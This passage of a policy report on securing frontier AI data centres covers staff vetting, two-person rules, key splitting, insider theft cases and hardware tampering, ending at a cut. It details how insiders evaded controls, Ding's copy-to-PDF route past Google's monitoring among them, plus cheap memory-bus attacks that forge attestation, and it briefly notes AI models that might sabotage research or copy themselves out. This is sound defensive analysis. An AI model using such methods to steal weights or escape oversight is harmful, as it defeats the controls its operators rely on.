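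Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (2026) that the engineer had lived in the United States for more than a decade and had a green card. American export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a ban based on those rules would probably not have kept him out. A clearance requirement would have, because the government ordinarily clears only citizens. A review of foreign contacts might have raised concerns if he had answered honestly. Citizenship alone is a poor test of loyalty, however, because cleared American citizens have also leaked secrets.

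The argument for excluding some foreign nationals from some jobs is that a hostile government can pressure even loyal workers by threatening relatives who still live under its control, and that American investigators may be unable to check records there. Even a small extra risk may be unacceptable when a worker could copy a frontier model's weights. The opposing view is that foreign researchers are a security asset. Dwoskin and colleagues report that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called in April for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for such workers.

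Just Security proposes matching scrutiny to the job. Most employees would need only immigration status and government watchlist checks. People who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would have their travel, finances and continuing foreign contacts reviewed. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. Defense exporters already take a similar approach, under rules that screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries and do not treat nationality alone as disqualifying.

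Under U.S. export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to their country and may require a license for that individual. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals to access defense technical data. Because a model might produce such data unexpectedly, Just Security suggests excluding some employees from weapons-related tests without barring them from the model altogether.

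A data center could exclude foreign nationals from unescorted work in the machine hall with relatively little disruption. Most researchers don't need to touch the racks, and employers can probably find cleared technicians more easily than they can replace a leading scientist. This would help protect model weights, but it would do much less to protect training methods, which researchers have to know to do their jobs. A developer that wanted equal protection for both would have to restrict the research itself, where excluded people would be hardest to replace.

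## Limiting what a trusted insider can do alone

Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira all held Top Secret clearances when they took classified material. Linwei Ding took AI trade secrets from Google, where his job entitled him to read much of what he copied. Better screening before hire might have stopped one or two of them. Other controls limit the damage one trusted person can do when screening fails.

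### Fewer people with less access

Least privilege is the rule that people and programs get only the access their work requires. It suits model weights well because, as RAND points out, most uses of a model don't require reading the whole weight file. A researcher can send prompts or submit a fine-tuning job through an interface that returns results but doesn't let them copy the weights. A model's architecture is harder to restrict because many more engineers need to know it.

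System administrators are the difficult case, since they often need broad access to keep machines running. Suppose a site has 200 of them, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, meaning that they work for an attacker willingly or under pressure. (The rate is illustrative, but it matches the ten spies among 10,000 employees in the National Research Council's example.) Then:

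chance of at least one = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

chance of at least two = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − (200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹) ≈ 1.7%

The first figure applies if any administrator can copy the weights alone, and the second applies if copying requires two administrators. The table repeats the calculation for smaller teams.

| Administrators | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
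| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.019% |

Cutting the team from 200 people to 20 lowers the risk almost as much as a two-person rule does, and nobody has to wait for a second signature. Doing both lowers the risk to about one in 5,000.

### Two-person integrity and dual authorization

Two-person integrity means that nobody may be alone with a protected asset, and the SL5 draft requires it in every red zone. The second person has to understand the work, because a guard who watches a technician replace a storage drive probably can't tell whether it is the faulty one. Microsoft's use of escorts for foreign engineers had the same weakness.

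Under dual authorization, the system carries out a sensitive command, such as exporting a checkpoint, only after one administrator requests it and another approves it. Thiergart and colleagues want it most for operations on protected models and the encryption keys that guard them. At least one of the two people approving an operation on weights must be a custodian with the highest internal clearance.

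Software can enforce this through an approval form, but whoever administers that software may be able to bypass it. Splitting the encryption key is stronger, because neither person then has a working key. One method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a straight line. Suppose the key is 42. The system picks a random slope, say 17, and gives each of three custodians one point on this line:

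y = 42 + 17x

The custodians receive the points (1, 59), (2, 76) and (3, 93). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off its value at x = 0, which is the key. A custodian with only one point can draw a line from it to any possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, because with ordinary arithmetic a single point could still give hints. With three custodians, the site can still recover the key if one is ill or refuses to cooperate.

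The method is vulnerable when two custodians combine their points, because the whole key then exists on one machine and an administrator of that machine could copy it. The custodians therefore need to combine their points inside a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it.

The general NIST catalog, on which the SL5 draft builds, warns that dual authorization can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response. A training site could let any one operator stop a run or cut the power, but require two to export a checkpoint or change the training code. A lone saboteur could still interrupt the run, but the developer could restart it from a checkpoint, whereas nobody can take back stolen weights.

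### Why betrayals are not independent

The 1.7% figure assumes that administrators are compromised independently of one another. Recruitment breaks that assumption, because a foreign service that controls one administrator can ask which colleagues are in debt or angry with their manager, and then approach them. If a lone compromised administrator has a one in ten chance of bringing in a colleague, the risk of having at least two compromised administrators roughly doubles, to 3.4%. Coercion can also raise the risk, because a government that can threaten one employee's relatives may be able to threaten the relatives of several.

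The NIST catalog suggests making collusion harder by rotating who approves requests. If exactly two of the 200 administrators are compromised and the system picks the second approver at random, the chance that it picks the thief's accomplice is one in 199. But a thief who submitted a request every working day would have about a 72% chance of being paired with the accomplice at least once in 250 days. The system should therefore lock the contents of a request before it picks the approver, so that a thief would have to risk showing the real request to an honest colleague.

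The calculation also leaves out honest, obliging colleagues who help an insider without conspiring with him. Snowden got other people's login credentials by asking for them, and one of Ding's colleagues scanned Ding's badge for him. An approver who likes a coworker and has 30 requests waiting may not read any of them closely.

### Snowden and removable media

Snowden was a contractor who administered computers for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reports that he removed more than 1.5 million classified documents. The committee was openly hostile to Snowden, and its staff did not interview him or his coworkers, so its findings about the agency's controls are probably more reliable than its account of his motives.

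More paperwork might not have fixed the failures in his vetting. In 2010, the CIA refused him access because of an entry in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, but the NSA had checked the database too early to see it. Investigators who reviewed him again in 2011 never spoke to his former CIA supervisors and had only his mother and his girlfriend as character references. He later passed a polygraph on the second attempt.

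In July 2012, a few weeks after a reprimand for an angry email exchange, Snowden began copying documents in bulk. He used common download tools that the NSA made available to administrators, and he searched colleagues' personal network drives with his administrator rights. Several coworkers gave him their credentials, and one of them later lost his clearance and resigned. When a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's drive was unusually full and asked why, he gave an explanation that fitted his job.

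That question was the best chance to catch him, and it depended on one curious colleague. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have prevented or greatly reduced the theft. These included automatically detecting the download tools, disabling removable media on computers that didn't need them, and requiring two people for any transfer to such media.

Removable media will matter at AI sites too. Thiergart and colleagues want to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Anything too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted drives, so staff would sometimes carry a complete copy of a model out of its enclave as part of their job. Encryption protects the copy only if the people carrying the drive cannot also unlock it, so the site should give the drive and the key to different pairs of people.

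### How slowly the NSA tightened its controls

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA drew up 40 security measures, which its director wanted finished by June 2015. In August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General reported on seven that dealt with privileged access, meaning the extra powers of administrators and similar users. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two partially, and had fallen short on the other three.

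Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms was one of the partial successes. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, so anyone who got into the room could reach the equipment directly. The agency also had not fully introduced technology to monitor privileged users.

The NSA had trouble even counting the people it wanted to restrict. Its list of staff who could use removable media had become corrupted in the months before the breach. Officials made everyone reapply, compared the number of applications with an earlier estimate they couldn't support, and reported the difference as a reduction. The number of authorized people then rose steadily over the next year. The count of privileged users followed a similar course.

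NSA managers replied that they had acted urgently and made extensive progress while keeping a large, constantly changing network running. They described their difficulty fairly, but a new AI site would have it easier because it can cap the number of administrators before anyone depends on that access.

### Schulte and the missing records

Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. After he restored his own access to a project, managers tried to remove his administrator rights, but prosecutors said he could still get into the system. In 2016, he copied a large part of the agency's collection of hacking tools and passed it to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it in March 2017. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024 for these and other crimes.

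The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force reviewed the loss in October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version of its report in 2020. The task force found that the unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them. It also found that users shared administrator passwords, that old data stayed available to users indefinitely, that there were no effective controls on removable media, and that the agency had not divided most of its sensitive hacking tools into compartments.

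The network did not monitor user activity either, so the CIA did not realize it had lost any data until WikiLeaks published the material about a year later. The task force acknowledged that if a hostile state had taken the data and not published it, the agency might still not have known. The task force could only estimate that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes were stolen. The upper figure is larger than the weights of many frontier models, so size alone would not have prevented someone from stealing such weights from that network.

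Shared passwords also make it harder to prove who did something. Schulte's lawyers argued that the network was so open that many people could have taken the files, and his first trial, in 2020, ended without a verdict on the main charges.

### Insider threat programs and the Teixeira case

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, had given WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents. It requires federal agencies that use classified networks to run insider threat programs. As the NIST catalog describes the requirement, an agency must do the following:

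- put a senior official in charge, and write a policy and a plan
- monitor what individual employees do on its classified computers
- train employees to recognize warning signs
- bring together information from other offices, such as personnel records, for analysis
- assess its own program

The main idea is to combine records. Quarrels with managers and large downloads are both common, but an analyst who sees one person do both in the same month has a reason to look further. The catalog cites "compelling evidence" that conflicts with colleagues and long-running resentment often precede some kinds of insider crime. Snowden and Schulte both fit that pattern, but Ding apparently did not.

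The order was nine months old when Snowden began his mass downloads, so the requirement alone was not enough to stop him. The House Intelligence Committee later set an October 2014 deadline for fully implementing the national insider threat policy on top-secret networks. At a shared site, the order would cover the agency's classified machines and related rules would cover cleared contractors, but a commercial tenant would need an insider threat program only if its lease required one. Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to set one up anyway, and to suspend an employee's access when warning signs appear.

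Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod and posted classified documents in online chat groups. His unit had seen warning signs but did not pass them on. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024.

According to the Air Force inspector general's December 2023 report on the case, a colleague or supervisor saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022. Supervisors told him the next month to stop looking into material he did not need, but someone saw him doing it again in January 2023. Some people in the unit knew they had to report the full details to security officials but chose not to, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general thought a proper report would probably have shortened the leaks by several months.

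Night shifts at the unit made it easier for the airman to misuse his access. A small crew worked without a supervisor, its members could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what they printed. Two-person integrity and limits on printing would have helped. But the more basic failure was that he had access to intelligence he had no need to know. He maintained the network that carried it, and that work did not require him to read it.

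### How Ding got past Google's checks

Google had more monitoring than the CIA unit, but Ding, a software engineer working on the systems that run Google's AI data centers, still copied documents for a year. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes guards, cameras, badge readers, a log of file transfers, and a data loss prevention system that monitored data leaving the network. Google also compared badge records with login addresses. If an employee's badge opened a door in California while their account logged in from elsewhere, the security team got an "Impossible Location Signal".

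Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because the new files no longer resembled the originals. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 files, spent about five months in China and helped raise money for a startup there.

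Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, when Ding was in China again. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and on December 8 he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented his own AI company to investors in Beijing. Google locked his laptop and searched his past activity only after learning this, and the search turned up the earlier uploads.

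Staff also checked camera footage that day and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three dates when he was abroad. The badge system had recorded only that his card was used, and people had assumed he was there. Requiring a fingerprint as well as a badge would have exposed this. The location alert might have too, if Ding had logged in from a Chinese address on one of those days.

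The logs that exposed the theft had existed since 2022. When Google first caught Ding, it accepted a signed statement from him instead of searching them, which delayed the discovery by three weeks. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement.

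In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. The seven counts of trade secret theft stand. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a sentence of one day short of a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

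Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should worry site operators who expect attackers from OC4 or OC5, RAND's classes for state operations, because Ding had no known help from an intelligence service and his method required only software that came with his laptop.

### What monitoring catches and what it costs

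Monitoring had a mixed record in these cases. Google's system detected one upload within a week but missed a year of earlier ones. At the NSA and in Teixeira's unit, colleagues noticed something odd before any automated alert stopped the theft. The CIA, which had no monitoring on the relevant network, noticed nothing. Four famous failures are not enough to establish how often monitoring works, because an employer that stops a thief early has little reason to publicize it. Records seem clearly useful after a theft, since Google used them to reconstruct in days what the CIA could only estimate.

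False alarms may be more manageable at a single site than across a whole government. If software wrongly flags one employee in 1,000 each day, a site with 500 staff would get about 125 false alarms over 250 working days. One or two analysts could investigate all of them properly. Ten such rules running independently would produce more than 1,000 false alarms a year, and analysts might start to dismiss them as the guards at Y-12 did.

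The effect on morale is harder to measure. The NIST catalog warns that using personnel records could raise serious privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers. In Teixeira's unit, people kept quiet because they expected security officials to overreact. A program that suspends someone after every report could discourage the reports it depends on. People would probably report more if the first response were one the employee could recover from, such as a conversation or a temporary limit on downloads.

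### Whether two-person rules slow research

AI researchers run many small experiments and change their code constantly. If each change needed a second person's approval, work would slow down, and a developer in a close race with a rival might drop the rule. Staff under pressure might also approve every change without reviewing it.

Thiergart and colleagues confine the strictest software rules to the weight enclaves. Inside an enclave, only tested and cryptographically signed code can run, and nobody can write and run code interactively. In the wider SL5 network, researchers can quickly try out code that has not been through full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment without direct access to weights. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves also belong there, so automated research can move quickly while unreviewed code stays out of the enclaves. The draft treats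 models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include defenses specific to them.

This answers much of the objection, but training, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings all need direct access to weights, so people doing that work would still face the delays. For example, an engineer trying to rescue a failing training run at night could not simply edit the code and try again.

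The physical rules also apply more widely than the software rules. The draft places every access point to the SL5 network in a red zone, including those in remote offices. Taken literally, the two-person rule would stop a researcher from running even a small, harmless experiment alone at the weekend. Thiergart and colleagues would need to relax this rule for rooms without model weights if they want the wider network to stay fast.

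Relaxing it would have a drawback, because researchers develop and discuss new methods on the wider network. Ding took designs and documentation, and rules that apply only to weights would have done little to stop him. To protect that material, a developer has to rely more on compartments, limits on copying and a prompt search of the logs when something looks wrong.

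## Detecting tampering with hardware

Controls on staff limit what a person can do with a machine, but they depend on the machine matching its manufacturer's design. A foreign service could alter hardware before it reaches the site, and an insider could add something to it during a repair. Tamper-evident equipment keeps a trace of interference that an inspector can find, while tamper-resistant equipment withstands interference, at least for a time.

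The most important parts to protect are accelerators, meaning GPUs and similar chips. The table follows one from the factory to disposal.

| Stage | What somebody could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Change the chip's circuits | X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on a sample |
| Shipment | Add a component, change the firmware (the chip's built-in software) or substitute a counterfeit | Seals, serial numbers and packaging |
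| Arrival | Swap boards between the loading dock and the rack | Comparison with a known good board, and a signed report from the chip |
| Operation | Attach a device to the wiring | Seals and sensors on the racks |
| Repair | Fit an altered spare part | An escort who understands the work, and a repeat of the arrival checks |
| Disposal | Take a drive that still holds data | A record that matches each drive to its destruction |

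### Tampering before delivery

Alterations at the factory are the hardest to find. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who changes a chip during manufacture can add a backdoor that bypasses every other protection on it. Changing equipment in transit is easier, and states have done it. Documents Snowden leaked include photographs of NSA staff opening an intercepted shipment of Cisco network equipment to plant a device.

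Attackers could also target hardware other than accelerators. IAPS warns that they could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and considers components made in China especially risky. A site that X-rays its GPUs but installs its cooling controllers without inspecting them would still be easy to sabotage through those controllers.

The NIST catalog suggests inspecting equipment when its packaging, specifications, factory or seller changes. The purchasing office is likely to learn of such a change first, so it has to tell the inspectors.

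### Why seals disappoint

A supplier can put a numbered seal on each crate of boards, and the site can put more on its racks. A seal should show the next inspector if somebody has been inside, but it doesn't keep anyone out as a lock does. Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without the inspector noticing.

A team at Los Alamos studied how to do this for 15 years. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, reports on 244 designs, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones. The team found a quick, low-tech way to defeat every one. These are the figures for the fastest attack on each design, by one well-practiced person:

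| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Expensive seals were not much harder to defeat. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the defeat time on average. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports that more than half of these designs were used in critical applications and 19% in nuclear safeguards.

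The times somewhat understate the effort required, because becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it. The evidence that inspectors would miss the tampering is also uneven. The team confirmed only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with real users or inspectors, and relied on its own judgment for 34%. But in a separate test at a 2006 symposium, a student tampered with packaging using low-tech methods, and 71 tamper-detection experts did no better at spotting it than random guessing.

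Much of the weakness comes from how people use seals. An attacker who can take a blank seal from the storeroom, or alter the list of serial numbers, doesn't need to forge anything. Johnston found simple, cheap countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seals, such as having inspectors practice on examples of attacked seals. However, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that users almost never made such changes.

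At little cost, the supplier could photograph each seal and send the pictures separately from the crates, and trained data center staff could compare them with the seals on arrival. This would probably stop a casual thief. But a state intelligence service that intercepts a shipment has days to work on a seal that may take a minute to defeat, so staff should inspect each crate further even if its seal looks intact.

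The Los Alamos team also proposed what it called an "anti-evidence" seal. A normal seal has to preserve a mark of tampering until someone looks, which gives the attacker time to hide the mark. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret when it is installed and erases it when somebody opens the container. The attacker has no mark to hide, and can't restore the secret because they never knew it.

Johnston and Warner listed practical problems with these seals, including battery life, false alarms and control of the secrets. They added that "nobody is interested in better seals." Battery life would matter less on a rack, which already has power. They also suggested sending a regular coded "all OK" message. A rack could do this, so that cutting the cable would stop the message and raise the alarm.

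### Inspecting a sample

Physical inspection can reveal tampering that a seal can't, such as an extra component under a chip. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward. Inspecting every board this way would be slow, so a site might examine a random sample.

Suppose the site receives 10,000 boards and inspects 300 of them, or 3%. Each altered board has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample, so:

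chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − 0.97^(number of altered boards)

If 1% of the boards (100 of them) are altered, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only three are altered, the chance falls to about 9%. Larger samples help:

| Altered boards | 300 inspected | 1,000 inspected | 6,300 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | More than 99% |
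| 3 | 9% | 27% | 95% |

Sampling detects a bad batch well but can easily miss a few targeted boards. If three boards in a delivery had been tampered with, the site would have to inspect nearly two-thirds of the delivery to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered board they examine and that the supplier can't influence which boards they pick. If they miss half of the altered boards they examine, the 95% falls to about 78% and the 9% to about 4%.

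The number of altered boards an attacker needs depends on the attacker's aim. Developers usually spread a large model over many accelerators, so a thief with three altered boards might see only parts of it. A saboteur, or a spy looking for a way into the management network, might need only one. The site could inspect every board that will hold encryption keys or control other machines, and a random sample of the rest.

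### Devices that erase their own keys

Equipment that holds encryption keys can react to an intruder without waiting for an inspector. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and chips that store keys and encrypt data. It has four levels of physical security, which the testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarizes in a comparison table. In simplified form:

| Level | Physical protection | Effect of opening the device |
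|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | None required |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows evidence of tampering | An inspector can see the damage |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, with sensors on covers and doors | The device erases its keys |
| 4 | A sensing envelope around the module, and defenses against deliberately induced faults | The device erases its keys, even if the intruder avoids the covers |

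Level 2, like a seal, works only if somebody inspects the device and knows what to look for. At Level 3, a thief who opens the device should find no keys in it. Level 4 also guards against attacks that alter the device's surroundings. Network Computing's *Certification Security Blanket*, which describes an earlier version of the standard, gives the example of supercooling, which can keep data readable in a memory chip after the power goes off.

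Thiergart and colleagues require at least FIPS Level 3 for the network encryptors that link sites. They set no FIPS level for accelerators that handle protected weights, but they want tamper protection for the computing cores and memory, where data has to be unencrypted while the chip works on it. The response to tampering may include erasing that data.

Erasure is harder to apply to 10,000 accelerators than to a few encryptors. If, for illustration, each board had one false alarm every ten years, the site would have almost three a day, and each could interrupt a training run. Staff under pressure might then ask for less sensitive sensors. A sealed enclosure also has to let out a lot of heat.

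Responsibility for this protection can be split between companies. AMD's *Physical Security* describes a monitoring function that can erase a stored key on some of AMD's programmable chips, but leaves coatings and enclosures to the equipment maker. A buyer has to check the protections from both companies.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a customer's data from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the data before it leaves the protected area, so an administrator who copies the server's memory should get only scrambled data. Attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, that identifies the chip and the software it is running.

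Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this works on two recent generations of Nvidia's accelerators:

1. The manufacturer fuses an identity key into each GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, a fixed part of the chip called the root of trust helps check that Nvidia signed the firmware. The GPU runs only signed firmware.
3. The GPU and the customer's protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer inside the server) agree on a temporary encryption key for data passing between them.
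4. The customer checks the GPU's attestation report against the expected identity, firmware and settings.
5. If the report is correct, the customer's programs can run.
6. At the end of the session, the GPU clears its data and destroys the temporary keys.

Every board can produce an attestation report, which avoids the sampling problem. The report should reveal a counterfeit GPU or unapproved firmware. It won't necessarily reveal a recording device clipped to the wiring, because it covers only the chip and its software. It also wouldn't reliably reveal a backdoor built into the circuits before the factory added the identity key.

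Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt data sent over NVLink, the high-speed connection between GPUs, but the older Hopper GPUs do not. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted data, though suitable recording equipment may be hard to obtain.

Both generations rely on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor. Intel's main version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A flaw in either can undermine an Nvidia GPU's protection, even if the GPU itself works perfectly.

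Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found Nvidia's system proprietary, highly complex and hard for outsiders to inspect. They had to reconstruct how it works before they could study its security.

### Cheap attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access defeat trusted execution environments cheaply. All three used an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost less than $50 and the WireTap setup about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Both worked on servers with older DDR4 memory.

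The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. The equipment cost under $1,000 to build with secondhand parts and simple soldering tools, while an earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attack affected nearly all the trusted execution environments for servers then on sale.

The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location to the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn to recognize patterns without breaking the encryption. Nvidia's encryption between the processor and the GPU avoids this by changing one of its inputs with every message. Intel and AMD had accepted the weaker method for main memory. For Intel, this helped increase the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

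Chuang and colleagues used the patterns to extract a secret attestation key from an Intel server whose official status was up to date. With that key, they could forge reports that an unprotected machine was secure. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and run GPU jobs without protection while the customer's checks still passed.

This means an attacker might not have to enter the data center. They could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use forged reports to persuade a careless developer to send model weights to their own machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers check a machine's location or accept only specific processors they know are in secure buildings. A national site could easily keep a list of its processors, since it records every server it installs.

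Stealing data from a server at the site would probably take more than an interposer. Chuang and colleagues also changed the server's operating system to control the timing and the location of data in memory. A technician with an interposer but no administrator account would probably need an accomplice, which is a good reason not to give one person both physical and administrator access.

### The vendors' replies

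Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings. They answer that their products were never meant to stop attacks of this kind:

| Company | Affected products | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | SGX (an older type of protected environment) and TDX, on several generations of Xeon server processors | Such physical attacks remain out of scope |
| AMD | SEV-SNP, including on Zen 5 processors | Physical attacks are out of scope, and no fix is planned |
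| Nvidia | GPU attestation, through the weakness in the main processor | Acknowledged the report |

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports Nvidia's reply. In a fuller reply on the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) recommended an integrity setting on some newer processors that adds protection against methods like Battering RAM. The setting would not necessarily help against TEE.fail, which reads memory without altering it. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the encryption in its current processors.

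A company may still fix a vulnerability that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that needs physical access. AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 even though it was outside the threat model.

Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic physical attacks" among the threats their system should withstand and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. Their stated goals include preventing interposers on memory connections from leaking data. Yet the system depends on processors from Intel and AMD, which both exclude interposers from the threats their processors should withstand.

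The vendors have a reasonable case for an ordinary data center, where the operator keeps strangers away from the servers. Their case is much weaker when customers use trusted execution environments because they don't trust the operator. An AI company that puts its weights on a government machine may be in that position, as may an agency that rents space in a company's building. The technology can still protect either of them against a remote hacker or an administrator who never touches the hardware, but they also need guards, vetting and two-person rules to protect against the people who service the racks.

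Even the protection against remote administrators has had flaws. Tom's Hardware reports that malicious startup software on AMD servers could bypass SEV-SNP and forge attestation reports without an interposer.

### Repairs

An attacker can use a repair as an excuse to open a rack. The repair also explains the shutdown, so an operator who later finds a gap in the records may not be suspicious. In their experiments, Chuang and colleagues slowed the memory down to make it easier to read, so a server that returns from repair with slower memory is worth checking for tampering.

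The escort should check the serial numbers of the old and new parts against the work order, and the site should treat each spare as a new delivery. After the repair, somebody other than the technician can photograph the open server and compare the photo with a reference picture before resealing the rack. A fresh attestation report also helps, but it could show nothing wrong even with an interposer in place.

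Manufacturers often want failed boards back before they will honor a warranty. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but the board may have small memories that keep firmware and settings without power. A site that handles classified data may therefore have to keep the board and give up the warranty.

### Destroying storage media

Drives hold their data for years without power. NIST's guidance on media distinguishes three ways to sanitize them. Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands. Purging is meant to defeat even laboratory recovery. Destruction is meant to do the same, and it also makes the drive unusable.

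Overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives because they keep spare storage that normal commands can't reach. A failed drive may not accept commands, but a laboratory could still recover data from its chips. Magnetic erasers, which work on hard disks, have no effect on solid-state memory.

One way to make a drive's data unreadable is to encrypt everything from the drive's first day and later destroy the key. Destroying the key takes seconds and works even on a broken drive, provided that the key was never stored on it and nobody kept a copy. The NSA requires classified solid-state drives to be ground into particles about two millimeters across. A developer could reasonably both destroy the key and grind the drive for any drive that has held frontier weights.

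Drives are most vulnerable between removal and destruction. A hypothetical site with 20,000 drives, of which 1% fail each year, would have about four to destroy every week. If they pile up in a cupboard, an insider could swap one for a similar drive without changing the total. Two people should match each drive's serial number when it leaves the rack and again at the grinder.

### What chip makers would have to build in

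A site can buy better seals in a week, but it can't add security circuits to a finished chip. The SL5 draft asks developers to put these features into their contracts for accelerators:

- an identity key and root of trust inside the chip
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls, so that even an administrator of the surrounding server can't override it
- encryption on the connections between accelerators
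- checks that allow only signed firmware and programs to run
- attestation, including between accelerators before they exchange data
- protection against physical tampering for the cores and memory

Before accepting a delivery, the developer would test these features on a sample, for example by trying to load unsigned firmware and to read protected memory from the server.

Chip designers have to include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so buyers need to influence chips that are still in design. Otherwise they will have to wait for later chips, as Intel's customers will have to do to get stronger encryption after the memory attacks.

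Current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend partly on the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues point to a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that doesn't require customers to trust the main processor, but they are unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. A single site probably has little influence over a chip maker with a long waiting list, but several governments and AI companies asking for the same features might have more.

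Signed firmware also makes the chip maker a target. Under the draft, accelerators would accept any firmware with the manufacturer's valid signature, so an attacker who stole the signing key or recruited the right employee could pass off malicious firmware as genuine. Thiergart and colleagues would extend staff screening to outside developers of critical hardware, but the site would still depend on how well the manufacturer guards its key.

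## Keeping military and civilian work apart

A site that serves both scientists and the armed forces must decide how much equipment they will share. Sharing costs less and leaves fewer machines idle. But every shared part could carry classified data to someone without a clearance, or malicious code into a weapons program. The table lists five arrangements that American laboratories have used, from the strongest separation to the weakest. The approvals in the first four rows follow the usual rule for classified systems, while Oak Ridge has published its own.

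| Arrangement | What the two sides share | What staff clean | Likeliest leak | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machines (El Capitan and Tuolumne) | Building and much of the software | Nothing in normal use | A person or drive that moves between them | Officials authorize each machine separately |
| A permanent move (Venado) | The hardware, but never at the same time | Software and firmware before the move | Malicious code from the civilian period | The official who accredits the classified system |
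| Physical switching (Red Storm) | Processors, in turn | Memory in the section that changes sides | Data left in an overlooked component | The accrediting official, who must accept the switch design |
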